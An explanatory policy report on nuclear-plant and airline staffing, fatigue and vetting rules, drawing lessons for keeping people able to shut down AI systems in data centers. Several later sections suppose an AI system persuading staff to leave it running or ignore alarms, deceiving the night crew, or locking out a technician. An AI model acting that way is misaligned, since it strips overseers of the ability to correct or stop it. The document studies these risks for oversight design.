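- no more than 26 hours in any 48 hours
- no more than 72 hours in any seven days
- at least 10 hours off between work periods, or 8 when a crew is changing schedules
- at least one break of 34 hours in any nine days

Suppose an operator works from 7 p.m. on Monday to 7 a.m. on Tuesday and starts again at 7 p.m. that evening. Her replacement on Wednesday morning is three hours late, so she stays until 10 a.m. She has worked 15 hours in the past 24, which is legal, and she had 12 hours off between shifts. But she has worked 12 + 15 = 27 hours in the past 48, one more than the limit. The company can exclude ordinary handover time from the count, but not time spent covering for a late colleague.

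She could legally have stayed until 9 a.m. After that, the fatigue rule bars her from filling her position, even though the staffing table may still require someone in it. According to the eCFR, the company can waive the limit in some circumstances, but only if someone assesses her face to face no more than four hours before the extra work begins and the company documents its reasons.

Companies must also control hours over longer periods. They can give operators on 12-hour shifts an average of at least 2.5 days off a week, which leaves up to 54 hours of work, or they can cap average hours at 54 a week, measured over no more than six weeks. The two options allow the same average hours for these operators but not for guards. Guards on 12-hour shifts get three days off a week under the first option, which leaves 48 hours, so the second lets a company work them six hours longer each week. The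 Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, had asked to replace the days-off requirement with a 54-hour average over a whole calendar quarter, according to the Federal Register (2011).

The requirements are looser when a reactor is shut down for an outage, which is often when there is the most work to do. For the first 60 days, operators working on the outage need only three days off in every 15. With 12-hour shifts, that allows about 67 hours a week.

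The NRC had issued similar guidance long before the current rule. Its *Nuclear Power Plant Staff Working Hours* describes a 1982 policy that staff should not work more than 16 hours in a 24-hour period, 24 hours in 48, or 72 hours in seven days. That policy was already in place when Peach Bottom's crews were working extensive overtime. The present limits are easier to enforce because an inspector can check them against time records. However, they control only when people work, so an operator who spends her ten hours off awake with a sick child can comply and still be tired on her next shift.

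### Who may enter alone

Before granting a worker unescorted access, a company verifies the worker's identity, checks their employment, criminal and credit history, and requires a psychological assessment. For a foreign national, verifying identity can include confirming immigration status with an independent source. Anyone who has not passed these checks may still be able to enter with an escort.

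The company must then periodically recheck the worker's criminal history and credit, and a supervisor must review the worker every year. Behavioral observation continues between these checks. Companies also report access information to the FBI's Threat Screening Center.

*Analysis of Human Reliability Program Data* (Chirayath, 2024) gives two main objectives for human reliability programs: to prevent and limit insider threats, and to ensure that people with access to critical assets are reliable and physically and mentally suitable. Each check gives only indirect evidence of whether a person is a threat or is unsuitable. A criminal record shows what someone has been caught doing, and heavy debts may make a person easier to bribe. A psychological assessment depends partly on what the person chooses to disclose. Aviation also screens its pilots, but a co-pilot deliberately crashed a Germanwings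 airliner in 2015.

### The proposal of June 2026

On June 26, 2026, the NRC proposed relaxing parts of both systems. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) responds to a May 2025 executive order in which President Trump directed the agency to rewrite its regulations and reduce unnecessary burdens. The NRC estimates that the whole package, which also covers spent fuel and classified information, would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said in the announcement that the current rules reflect "the threats and technologies of the past" (NRC, 2026).

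The random testing rate would fall from 50 to 25 percent a year for most plant employees, raising a worker's chance of going a whole year without a random test from about 61 to about 78 percent. The rate would stay at 50 percent for licensed operators, guards, the staff who run the testing program and supervisors of safety or security work. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it would also stay at 50 percent for contractors and vendors. The NRC points to about 35 years of data in which contractors tested positive two to three times as often as employees. That is a good reason to concentrate on contractors, but employees had those lower rates while being tested more often than they would be under the change, so the data cannot show how they would behave with fewer tests.

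Another change would make cheating harder by letting plants use saliva for every kind of test. They may now use it only when a collector has to watch the worker give the sample. Workers normally give urine in private, which lets some of them substitute a synthetic version.

The main proposed change to the fatigue rules covers what the NRC calls a sequestration event, when staff have to stay at the plant because of, for example, a severe storm, an epidemic or a failure of local infrastructure. A company could replace the normal limits with alternative ones for up to 60 days, and would need to apply only if it wanted longer. The change is modeled on the COVID-19 pandemic, when the NRC considered exemptions plant by plant. A tired crew is better than no crew during a storm, but 60 days is a long time to rely on tired staff. Companies would also stop sending the NRC annual fatigue reports, though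 they would keep the records for inspectors.

The NRC would drop the repeat credit check for access, which it says adds little. Companies could check criminal records less often if they joined a continuous monitoring program, such as an FBI service that automatically reports new criminal activity. Continuous monitoring could well be an improvement, because companies would learn of an arrest soon after it happened.

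The change to supervisors' reviews is harder to defend. A supervisor who saw a worker often enough to form a reasonable opinion would no longer have to conduct the annual review. But frequent contact does not ensure that a supervisor will act on a problem. At Peach Bottom, shift supervisors saw their operators every night, and some supervisors slept on duty with them.

The proposed package would also remove the current requirement that plants have at least ten armed responders. Each company would instead determine how many it needed to meet a general standard of protection, and with the NRC's prior approval it could rely entirely on police or other outside armed responders. The NRC would have to judge whether each company's number was adequate, which takes more expertise than checking compliance with a fixed minimum. The NRC is also losing experienced people. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule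 allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes Commissioner Bradley Crowell telling Congress that those who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks".

The proposal was apparently not yet final by late October 2026. On October 22, the NRC described a different rule, on reusing government test data, as the first major change to its reactor regulations under the executive order. According to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, the order called for final rules within 18 months, by November 23, 2026.

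### Vetting staff at AI facilities

Limits on work hours would be the easiest part to copy. A data center already needs to know who is in the building, and an inspector could check its time records without understanding AI. A regulator would have to decide whom to cover. The reason for exempting nuclear engineers would not apply to an analyst who monitors a model's behavior at night, because there might be no one to check her judgment before it matters.

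Random testing and behavioral observation work less well with a small crew. Workers in a small group can more easily guess when the next random test is due, so the NRC proposes that plants with few staff pool their workers with those of other sites for testing. A lightly staffed data center could do the same. But pooling would not help with observation, because a technician who works alone has no colleague to notice that he is drunk or behaving strangely. The NRC has also proposed letting some very small reactors observe staff by live video, which would work only if the person watching was alert.

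Background checks might identify a thief, a person with a history of violence or someone with ties to a hostile group, all of whom are real risks at a building full of expensive chips. The checks are much less suited to detecting a worker whom an AI system has persuaded to leave it running. She could be sober, rested, solvent and law-abiding, and she might believe she was doing the right thing. Her work might improve, in which case colleagues trained to notice declining performance would see nothing wrong.

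An AI system that helped staff with their daily work would have months to earn their trust and could talk to everyone on every shift, so it might persuade even a trained technician to ignore an alarm. A second person on duty would offer little protection if the system had persuaded both.

A check at hiring or every few years cannot detect a change of mind during a shift. An employer could reduce this risk by restricting how staff communicate with the system they are supposed to be able to stop. More screening would not replace this restriction on the job.

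Loyalty to the employer is a different problem, and vetting could make it worse. Nuclear companies run the access program themselves, under NRC rules, so the employer makes the first judgment about who is trustworthy. At a reactor, that judgment mostly fits the public interest, because the company and the public fear the same saboteur. At a data center, the company may be just as afraid of an employee who cuts the power to a profitable system without good reason as it is of a saboteur. It could treat independence as a warning sign and gradually select people who would never cut the power. They would pass every check and still fail the fifth question of the five-part test, whether the person on duty is willing to act.

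Drug and alcohol testing also raises strong privacy objections. Under current NRC rules, a worker who cannot produce enough urine within three hours must see a specialist within five business days. If the worker cannot get the evaluation in time, the company treats this as an attempt to cheat and permanently denies access. The NRC now proposes to allow ten days when there is a good reason for the delay. Pillsbury expects that unions may resist another NRC proposal, which would allow passive drug and alcohol screening at some small reactors as workers walk through a portal.

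Canada's Federal Court upheld pre-placement and random drug and alcohol testing for workers in safety-critical jobs at high-security nuclear sites, according to OHS Canada's *CNSC applauds Federal Court ruling upholding drug, alcohol testing for safety-critical positions*. The CNSC, Canada's nuclear regulator, defended the tests as necessary for nuclear safety and security. To justify similar tests, a data center owner would need to show a comparable danger. That would be easier for the few people able to shut down a powerful model than for all technicians who replace fans.

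Vetting also makes hiring harder. Checks take time, some applicants fail, and others never apply because they object to the questions. Checks on immigration status could slow the hiring of foreign specialists. If a law required vetted staff on every shift and there were too few of them, companies would probably ask the ones they had to work longer hours, as Philadelphia Electric did at Peach Bottom.

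The NRC let the builders of two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia escort some construction workers instead of enrolling them in a fitness-for-duty program, and it now proposes to make that option generally available. Data centers could likewise escort visiting contractors and reserve full vetting for the staff who can stop the machines. But a technician who spends the night escorting a visitor would be unavailable for other monitoring.

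## New US reactor rules that need fewer operators

Designers of new reactors are trying to reduce the need for staff on shift. They argue that a reactor that can shut itself down and stay cool without help does not need the crew that the 1983 table prescribes for a large plant. The NRC has largely accepted this argument, first for one company's design and then, in 2026, in a general rule.

### The exemption route

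A company that wants a smaller crew than the table requires can ask for an exemption. *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests* (Persensky, Szabo and colleagues, 2005) explains how NRC staff should judge the request. The company must show that the public would be about as safe as under the existing rule. It describes how people and machines will run the plant, lists the functions that keep the plant safe, and decides which of those functions people will perform. It then uses this to work out the tasks, jobs and crew size, and may test the crew in exercises.

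NuScale Power, an American designer of small reactors, planned to run up to 12 of them from one control room. The rule's staffing table covers at most two reactors per control room, and another paragraph requires a licensed operator at the controls for each fueled reactor, so NuScale could have needed as many as 12. In 2015 NuScale proposed six licensed people for the whole plant, and the NRC accepted that number after simulator tests. The company then asked for three. The NRC approved the three-person crew in May 2021, in an evaluation reproduced in Shaver (2021), *NuScale Power, LLC Submittal of the Approved Version of NuScale Topical Report*. A plant that wants to use this crew size must still apply for an exemption, but it can cite the approval.

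Three licensed people, two senior operators and one operator, could run NuScale's plant of 12 small reactors, while a single large reactor needs four. With five shift rotations, NuScale's plant would need 15 licensed people. Putting one operator at the controls of each reactor would have required 60 operators, before counting senior operators.

NuScale tested three-person crews on three scenarios in a simulator of the 12-reactor control room. One involved damage to a reactor core. Another combined a serious event at one reactor with further problems at a second. The third affected every reactor at once, and the crew had to shut them all down by hand. The crews completed every task but one, an administrative job with no deadline that they dropped to deal with a reactor. Only three of the 20 events in the scenarios had come up in their training.

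NRC staff noticed that all three operators had started each test in the control room, although the plan lets one be anywhere on site. NuScale replied that the third operator would have ample time to return. The staff accepted this because the approval applies only if the plant needs no operator action to handle any accident it is designed to withstand. According to *Elimination of the Shift Technical Advisor for the NuScale Design* (Doane, 2021), automatic equipment puts each reactor in a safe state for at least 72 hours, even if some equipment fails. NuScale identified only two important human actions, both for more extreme accidents, and one operator can perform either from the control room.

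NuScale also dropped the shift technical advisor, an engineer the NRC added to crews after Three Mile Island. The agency said in 1980 that better training and control rooms might eventually make the post unnecessary, but never defined how much better they had to be. As late as 1993, its staff thought plants still needed an advisor. NuScale's software continuously tracks the main safety functions and directs operators to the right procedure, which is much of what an advisor does. It seems a weaker substitute for the advisor's independence, because it may pick the wrong procedure if a sensor is wrong, whereas an engineer might notice that two readings cannot both be true.

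The tests also measured only part of a crew's job. The NRC asked whether three people could manage the most demanding work, and the scenarios were suitably hard. But Peach Bottom's operators fell asleep on quiet nights, when they had too little to do. A test full of alarms cannot show whether three people will stay alert through months in which 12 reactors run without intervention.

### A staffing plan instead of a table

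On March 30, 2026, the NRC published Part 53, a set of licensing rules for new reactors. It is optional and took effect on April 29, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Part 53 has no equivalent of the staffing table. According to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), a law firm's briefing, companies can now routinely propose the kinds of crew that previously required exemptions.

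The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* (2026) sets out the analysis that replaces the table. A company describes how it will run the plant in normal conditions and in emergencies. It identifies the safety functions and assigns each to people, automation, equipment or the physical properties of the reactor. If the plant depends on people to limit accidents, the company must explain why its proposed number of operators is sufficient in every mode of operation, and support this with studies of how people would do the work. Once the NRC approves the plan, the company must follow it.

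NRC reviewers will judge these plans using the 2005 guidance on exemptions. In a March 2026 supplement, the NRC instructs them to read "staffing plan" in place of "exemption request" in much of that document, so the procedure for exceptions is now the normal one. The NRC also notes that the old table could require too few operators for a new design as well as too many. That is a fair point, but a company has little reason to propose a larger crew than it needs.

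Engineering help no longer has to be on site, but someone with suitable qualifications and knowledge of the plant must be available to the crew in all conditions. The draft rule would also have made companies state how many maintenance and other support staff they needed. After the Nuclear Energy Institute objected, the NRC (2026) agreed, in its response to public comments, to require only a description of these workers' positions and responsibilities. It refused a request from the company Hybrid Power Technologies to delete the whole section on the role of staff.

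### Plants that do not rely on operators

Part 53 goes further for what it calls a *self-reliant-mitigation facility*, a plant that can limit the effects of an accident without human help. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* (2026) gives five criteria, all of which the design must meet:

1. The plant meets the NRC's main safety standards without relying on anyone to act during an accident.
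2. Risk assessments show acceptable results for the analyzed events, again without human action.
3. The company's assignment of functions leaves no function required for safety dependent on people.
4. The plant's response uses only features that plausible human errors cannot disable and that do not plausibly need a person to step in when equipment fails.
5. No important human action is needed even to provide adequate backup layers of protection.

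The fourth criterion addresses what went wrong at Three Mile Island, where the crew cut back cooling water that the core needed. At a self-reliant plant, a confused operator should not be able to make an equivalent mistake.

Such a plant uses generally licensed reactor operators, whom the NRC does not license individually. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Generally licensed reactor operators* (2026) automatically licenses anyone whose job may involve working the controls and who observes the rule's restrictions. The company trains and examines its operators under an NRC-approved program and sends the agency their names once a year. The NRC can still suspend an individual's license for illegal drugs, violations or hazardous conduct.

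These operators still have substantial duties under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators* (2026). They must be able to interpret plant data, evaluate an emergency, start a shutdown, direct maintenance staff, carry out the emergency plan and notify the authorities. They can also approve an emergency departure from the plant's license, which requires a senior operator at older plants.

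A self-reliant plant must have enough operators to monitor its fueled reactors continually and to ensure that someone is always responsible for the plant. But the NRC told commenters that such a plant might not have staff on site around the clock. Part 53 requires every plant to give its operators a way to shut the reactor down immediately from wherever they are. An off-site operator could therefore fail the first question of the five-part test, whether the person was there, but would still have to pass the fourth, whether the person could act.

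Part 53 gives operators less control over other people and machines. Colleagues do not need the operator's consent to use other equipment that affects the reactor's power. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements* (2026), a licensed person only has to be monitoring the plant at the time. The rules also allow a reactor to adjust its output automatically in response to outside signals, such as changes in demand. Either an operator or an automatic system must be able to refuse a signal that would endanger the plant.

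### The proposed rule for microreactors

In 2026 the NRC also proposed Part 57, for microreactors and other reactors with similarly low risks. Microreactors produce on the order of tens of megawatts of heat, roughly a hundredth as much as a large reactor. According to the NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, companies could design them to operate remotely or autonomously, with staffing and qualification requirements that reflect a smaller role for operators. Companies could also propose their own fitness-for-duty programs where safety does not depend on operators' actions. The NRC would use targeted inspections instead of full-time resident inspectors, even though a permit could cover sites in populated areas.

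The proposal would let the NRC license many identical reactors at once, and its summary gives no maximum number of reactors per operator, so one person might watch many of them. If a company ran 50 microreactors on separate sites, the old table would require 1,000 licensed staff, assuming four per shift at each site and five rotating crews. If four people per shift could monitor and control all 50 reactors from a remote operations center, the company would need 20.

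Part 57 was still a proposal in May 2026. It responds partly to Executive Order 14300, which in May 2025 told the NRC to rewrite its rules and create a process for licensing small reactors in large numbers. The order also asked the NRC to consider how far general licenses could cover the reactors or their parts. A general license applies automatically to anyone who meets its terms, and Part 53 already gives operators one.

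### The case for smaller crews

The safety argument for these changes is strong. The NRC's *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Human-System Considerations for Advanced Reactors* (2021) argues that keeping the hazard small is the most reliable way to ensure safety, because it works whether the trouble comes from an earthquake, a design flaw, a maintenance error or an attack. A reactor with less radioactive material has less to release. Passive systems rely on natural processes, such as the circulation of warm water, so they do not fail because the power goes out or an operator forgets a step. In some designs, the nuclear reaction also slows by itself as the reactor heats up.

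Small reactors also have less electricity to sell, so it is harder for them to afford a large crew. NuScale set out to keep its staff costs below the industry average, according to Reuters Events' *NuScale targets SMR staff costs below nuclear industry average*. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* reports that the NRC expects Part 53 to reduce the number of exemptions, which could make licensing cheaper and faster over time.

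Power demand from AI data centers adds to the pressure for these rules, but the change began well before the current data center boom. NuScale proposed its six-person crew in 2015, and NRC staff were considering plants without licensed operators by March 2021. The opening section of Executive Order 14300 names artificial intelligence among the energy-intensive industries that nuclear power could supply. This demand probably explains some of the hurry since 2025, especially the push to license reactors in large numbers, better than it explains why the new rules give operators a smaller role.

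### The case against

Passive systems can still fail. The NRC's 2021 paper quotes a report by Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research center, which lists mechanical failure, structural failure and sabotage as possible causes. The safety analysis also covers only the accidents that engineers thought to include. The accident at Three Mile Island, where operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor core, exposed this weakness. Part 53 requires engineering help for situations that procedures and training do not cover, which implies that the NRC expects such situations to occur.

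Like the proposed change for armed guards, Part 53 replaces a fixed staffing number with a safety argument that the NRC must judge. The company making the argument will save money if the NRC accepts it, and many of the new designs have little or no commercial operating history to check it against.

These objections are reasons for caution about particular designs, but they do not show that every reactor needs four licensed people. If a reactor can stay safe for days unattended, an operator who falls asleep is no longer much of a danger.

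### Why the reasoning does not carry over to AI

A reactor operator guards against physical accidents. Engineers can list most of them, calculate how the plant would respond, and sometimes design a reactor in which they cannot happen. Some data center hazards, such as overheating and fires, are similar. A company could reasonably argue that automatic equipment handles these and that it needs nobody on site for them.

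An AI staffing rule would give the person on duty a different job, guarding against the system's own conduct. Some reactors slow down as they heat up, but nobody knows how to build an AI system that reliably slows down as its behavior gets worse. Under the third criterion for self-reliant plants, a company would have to assign something other than people to notice misconduct. If it chose another AI system, its safety case would depend on the same kind of machine whose conduct was in doubt.

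The fourth criterion could even do harm. At a reactor, protecting safety equipment from human error keeps people from mistakenly turning off the cooling. If a data center owner applied the same idea to an AI system it considered essential, the protection might keep people from turning the system off.

A data center owner pays for everyone on the night shift, so it would have the same reasons as NuScale to show that three people can do the work of 12. The owner could submit a careful staffing plan and a simulator test in which the crew handled every equipment failure. A regulator could approve the plan on that evidence without asking whether the crew would recognize an AI system that was deceiving them.

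## The two-pilot cockpit

The NRC has moved from requiring a fixed number of operators to staffing plans that each company must justify. US airlines have had both kinds of rule for decades. 14 CFR 121.385, *Composition of flight crew*, requires airlines to have at least two pilots on every flight, one of them in command. Airlines must also carry any additional crew required by the aircraft's approved manual. One person cannot fill two of the required licensed jobs at the same time.

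A separate rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Minimum flight crew* (2014), requires each type of aircraft to have a minimum crew large enough for safe operation, considering each person's workload, how easily they can reach and use the controls, and the kind of flying the aircraft will do. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix D to Part 25* lists six basic functions to consider: controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions, navigating, communicating, running and monitoring the engines and systems, and making command decisions.

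### Measuring the work

*Minimum Flightcrew* (1993), non-binding guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, explains how to apply this rule. According to the guidance, the manufacturer usually chooses a crew size at the start of the design, and the evaluation then checks whether that crew can do the work. One method divides the time that tasks take by the time available. If a pilot has 60 seconds to do tasks that take 45, the workload is 75 percent. The FAA sets no absolute limit and uses such figures mainly to compare a new cockpit with one already proven in service.

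Experienced pilots then fly the aircraft in bad weather and busy airspace, on realistic work schedules and with equipment failures, and rate how hard they had to work. The FAA strongly recommends that airline pilots who routinely fly similar aircraft take part alongside test pilots. The ratings are subjective, and the FAA accepts in its guidance that precise measurement is impractical.

For a two-pilot aircraft, the manufacturer must also show that one pilot can fly and land it safely if the other becomes totally incapacitated at any point. One person can therefore fly a modern airliner, at least for the rest of a flight, and the second pilot is there largely in case the first one fails.

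The FAA's accident figures from January 1980 to July 1989 support this precaution. Pilots became incapacitated on 51 airline flights, and each time the other pilot recovered the aircraft normally. Charter and other smaller commercial operations had 32 such cases and 32 deaths, and flights under the general rules that cover private flying had 262 cases and 180 deaths. All the deaths occurred on single-pilot flights. The comparison probably exaggerates the danger of flying alone, because investigators are much more likely to hear about a lone pilot's collapse if the aircraft crashes, but the 51 airline recoveries are still strong evidence for a second pilot.

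Under the workload rule, the FAA could approve a one-pilot airliner, although it says it has been reluctant to do so. Section 121.385 forbids one, so even if a manufacturer persuaded the FAA that one person can handle all the work, US airlines would still need two pilots until the government changed the law.

### How the flight engineer disappeared

In the 1950s an airliner might carry a captain, a co-pilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. The flight engineer watched the engines, fuel and electrical systems. No rule like the two-pilot minimum protected that job on new aircraft. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight engineer* requires one on any airliner over 80,000 pounds if the government certified the type before January 2, 1964. For later types, the workload rule determines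 whether a flight engineer is required.

Manufacturers could therefore eliminate the position by automating the work. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main US pilots' union, opposed two-person crews on large new jets. In early 1981 President Reagan set up a task force to decide whether such crews would be safe. On July 2 it reported that they would be safe and that safety did not justify adding a third person. It also recommended that the FAA complete its guidance on minimum crews and keep it current, which eventually led to the 1993 document. ALPA accepted the findings, and flight engineers disappeared as airlines retired their older aircraft.

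Airline accident rates continued to fall as two-person crews became standard, which makes it hard to argue that the flight engineer was indispensable. The decline does not show that removing the engineer made flying safer, because engines, training and warning systems were also improving.

Regulators writing a staffing rule for AI facilities would face the same choice. If the law required enough people to do the work, each improvement in automation would justify a smaller crew. A fixed minimum would hold until someone changed it, but it could keep people on duty after they had nothing useful to do.

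### One pilot in cruise

In 2017, the aircraft manufacturers Airbus and Dassault asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to examine flights with fewer pilots at the controls, according to Forbes BiH. Airbus also worked with the airline Cathay Pacific on a plan to operate long flights by 2025 with one pilot in the cockpit for most of the flight. EASA commissioned a study from outside researchers led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre.

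Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, examined whether letting one pilot sleep during cruise while the other flies alone could be as safe as having two pilots in the cockpit. They listed what a two-person crew does in situations from routine radio calls to fires and hijackings, and worked out what would change with one person. They drew on published research, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey of pilots and two sets of experiments in Airbus simulators.

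European rules already let one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up. The proposed break was much longer. In the experiments, the resting pilot left the cockpit for 150 minutes, including time to recover from sleep and hear a briefing.

Pilot incapacitation was the hardest problem. In a 1971 experiment cited in the study, which simulated subtle incapacitation, colleagues took 30 seconds to four minutes to notice, averaging a minute and a half. Rutten and colleagues found no equipment that could match another pilot, who can notice sweating or an illogical action and ask about it. Software might detect strange commands, but a healthy pilot may give no commands for long periods in cruise. Flight attendants could look in every 15 minutes or so, but they would notice a problem later than someone in the next seat, and many cargo flights have no attendants.

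Fatigue made this problem worse. In the simulator, 80 percent of crews reported high fatigue during the period with one pilot, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. They also reported being bored throughout.

Waking the second pilot does not immediately solve the problem because of *sleep inertia*, the grogginess and poor judgment that follow sleep. Earlier research suggested it can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has about 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness without oxygen. The sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what had happened and put on a mask in that time.

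The experiments did not show that sleep inertia harmed performance. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been resting. But few crews took part, and the test was fairly gentle because the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. According to the study, pilots were also unlikely to obey a fixed recovery period. In an emergency, a captain who has just woken up is unlikely to wait for that period to end.

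The pilot flying alone also loses *cross-checking*, in which each pilot checks the other's actions and decisions. During a simulated medical emergency in the cabin, one pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion. The crew found the mistake only after the second pilot returned and the two reviewed the decision together. Cross-checking is meant to catch this kind of error, though one case in a small experiment cannot show how often it would happen.

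Toilet breaks were also a practical problem, because the lone pilot would have to stay strapped in and healthy pilots go a little more than two hours on average between visits.

The researchers concluded that equal safety could not currently be demonstrated, which is a weaker finding than that one pilot in cruise is dangerous. Manufacturers had not given them details of the new cockpit systems, so they could not judge how well those systems would work. They also did not expect the change to save airlines much money unless regulators relaxed limits on pilots' working hours.

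### One pilot throughout

In a companion report, *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) considered large airliners with only one pilot on board. Many small aircraft, including some business jets, already fly with one pilot. Regulators accept a lower level of safety for them partly because a crash would kill far fewer people.

The report considered several substitutes for the second pilot. A flight attendant with some flying training could take over in an emergency, but would have trouble staying proficient. A pilot on the ground could supervise several flights and help when needed, but that would require a secure and reliable link, and the ground pilot might be bored for hours before suddenly becoming very busy.

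Automation could also replace the second pilot. It would have to take over if the only pilot collapsed during takeoff or landing, when there is almost no time to respond. The aircraft would need to be able to abort a takeoff, choose an airport and land on its own. An airliner that could safely fly with one pilot could therefore, in practice, fly with none. The remaining pilot would mostly monitor the automation and decide what to do when something unforeseen happened.

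That job resembles the one an AI staffing rule would create. It also calls for good judgment after long periods of inactivity, and the report found little research on how boredom affects pilots' performance.

The survey suggests that partial incapacitation is common. On average, pilots noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, or between one and two times a year for someone who flies 800 hours annually. The figure is rough because the survey did not define the term and answers probably included ordinary exhaustion. It still implies that pilots compensate for each other far more often than accident records show.

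### What happened after the study

EASA accepted the conclusion, saying that equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits. It now plans to develop better warning, workload and pilot-monitoring systems for use with two pilots. EASA might consider a smaller crew only if these systems prove their benefit in normal service. Gilbert's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* describes this as a pause.

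This is more cautious than the NRC's approach to new reactors, because EASA wants the technology to work alongside the full crew first. An AI regulator could similarly require a company to run a new monitoring system with its existing night staff for several years before removing anyone.

On September 28, 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced that it would stop letting single pilots fly certain older Cessna Citation business jets designed for two pilots, according to the National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026). Exemptions had allowed this if pilots received particular training and checks. A review that began in 2024 found missing records, improper training and falsified checks. The FAA rescinded or refused to extend 13 of the 14 exemptions held under one part of its rules.

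The FAA also estimated that these jets, when flown by one pilot, had accidents at about twice the rate of similar Citations certified under the rules for small aircraft. Since both groups had one pilot, the comparison provides little evidence about the benefit of a second. The failures in training and checking are more relevant to other industries, where a regulator may also grant an exemption because of the conditions attached to it and then discover years later that companies have not been meeting them.

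Pilots' unions continue to oppose flying with fewer than two pilots. AVweb's *ALPA Renews Push for Mandatory ADS-B In* reports that in October 2026 ALPA, which represents more than 80,000 pilots, made keeping two-pilot crews one of its priorities. The European Cockpit Association calls single-pilot flying a gamble with safety.

The pressure affected the European study too. Rouwhorst (2025), in *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement*, writes that the subject proved very sensitive and drew growing attention from unions. EASA asked the researchers to stop promoting their website. They also avoided public conferences and put more effort into consulting interested groups, including pilots' associations, Airbus, Dassault and Embraer. The unions may be right about safety even though they want to protect jobs, and the researchers who reached the main conclusion did not work for the unions.

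### When both pilots stop watching

A second pilot does not help if both pilots stop paying attention at the same time. On October 21, 2009, the crew of Northwest Airlines Flight 188 flew more than 100 miles past Minneapolis, their destination. They had been out of radio contact for over an hour. They were using laptops and discussing the airline's new scheduling system while the autopilot flew the aircraft. They realized what had happened when a flight attendant called to ask about the arrival. The aircraft landed safely, and the FAA revoked both pilots' licenses.

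The second pilot had joined in the distraction, as had the operators at Peach Bottom who gathered around a computer game, and nothing the autopilot did prompted either pilot to look up.

In January 2024 both pilots of a Batik Air airliner fell asleep on a flight from Kendari to Jakarta in Indonesia. The captain had gone to sleep with the co-pilot's agreement, and then the co-pilot fell asleep unintentionally. The aircraft drifted off its route before the captain woke, but it landed safely.

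The incident shows that requiring two pilots does not guarantee that one is awake. It is also evidence against deliberately letting one sleep, since the only pilot on watch, the co-pilot, dozed off. A longer scheduled rest might leave pilots fresher overall, but the European researchers could not say whether it would.

### Skill that fades

Pilots who are awake and attentive must still be able to take over from the automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested whether they can in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They had 16 airline pilots handle routine and unusual situations in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation the pilots could use. They graded the pilots' flying and asked them what they were thinking about.

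The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, even if they seldom practiced. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires. Without a map display, some lost track of where they were. Others struggled to decide what to do next or to recognize that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more when the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

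With only 16 pilots, the study is too small to give a reliable figure for how fast skill declines, and it does not prove that mind-wandering caused the mistakes. But the difference between the two kinds of skill matters for a shutdown rule. A technician may still remember how to cut the power to a computer room after years of never doing it, but her ability to work out what the machines are doing and whether to stop them would probably fade sooner. A drill that tested only whether she could find the switch would not detect that decline.

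### When the required person is the danger

On March 24, 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit on the way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The co-pilot locked him out and set the autopilot to descend into the French Alps. All 150 people on board died.

Two qualified pilots were on the aircraft, as the law required. The captain was willing to act, but a reinforced door designed to keep out hijackers kept him from the controls. He failed the first and fourth questions of the five-part test. The co-pilot could have passed the first four, which shows that the ability to act is also a source of danger.

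Within days EASA recommended that at least two authorized people be in the cockpit at all times. When one pilot went to the toilet, a flight attendant usually came in. US airlines already did this. In 2016 EASA relaxed the advice and let airlines decide whether to follow it after assessing their own risks. Germanwings' parent company, Lufthansa, dropped the practice at its airlines the following year, saying it did not make flights safer.

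There was a reasonable case for relaxing the rule that a flight attendant must sit in when one pilot leaves the cockpit. The attendant had little to do there, might not understand what the remaining pilot was doing, and might not be strong enough to intervene. Each exchange of people also required opening the secure door. But an attendant can open the door from the inside, and a witness may deter a wavering pilot. Crashes caused deliberately by pilots are so rare that nobody can measure the rule's effect.

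A single pilot in cruise would recreate the same danger for up to two and a half hours at a time. Better automation might help, but Rutten and colleagues say that an aircraft would have to prevent an incapacitated pilot from interfering with the controls. That could save everyone on board an airliner, but as with the reactor protections against human error, the same safeguard could be harmful in a data center if an AI system classified a technician as unfit and locked her out.

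### Why the rule has lasted

The two-pilot rule has survived partly because both pilots have real work to do. One normally flies while the other monitors, talks to controllers and checks decisions. Cruise may be dull, but every flight includes a takeoff and a landing, so they regularly use their skills together. The FAA's guidance says that each crew member's duties should ensure "continuous involvement and awareness". By contrast, someone whose main job is to respond when an AI system misbehaves might go an entire career without having to do it.

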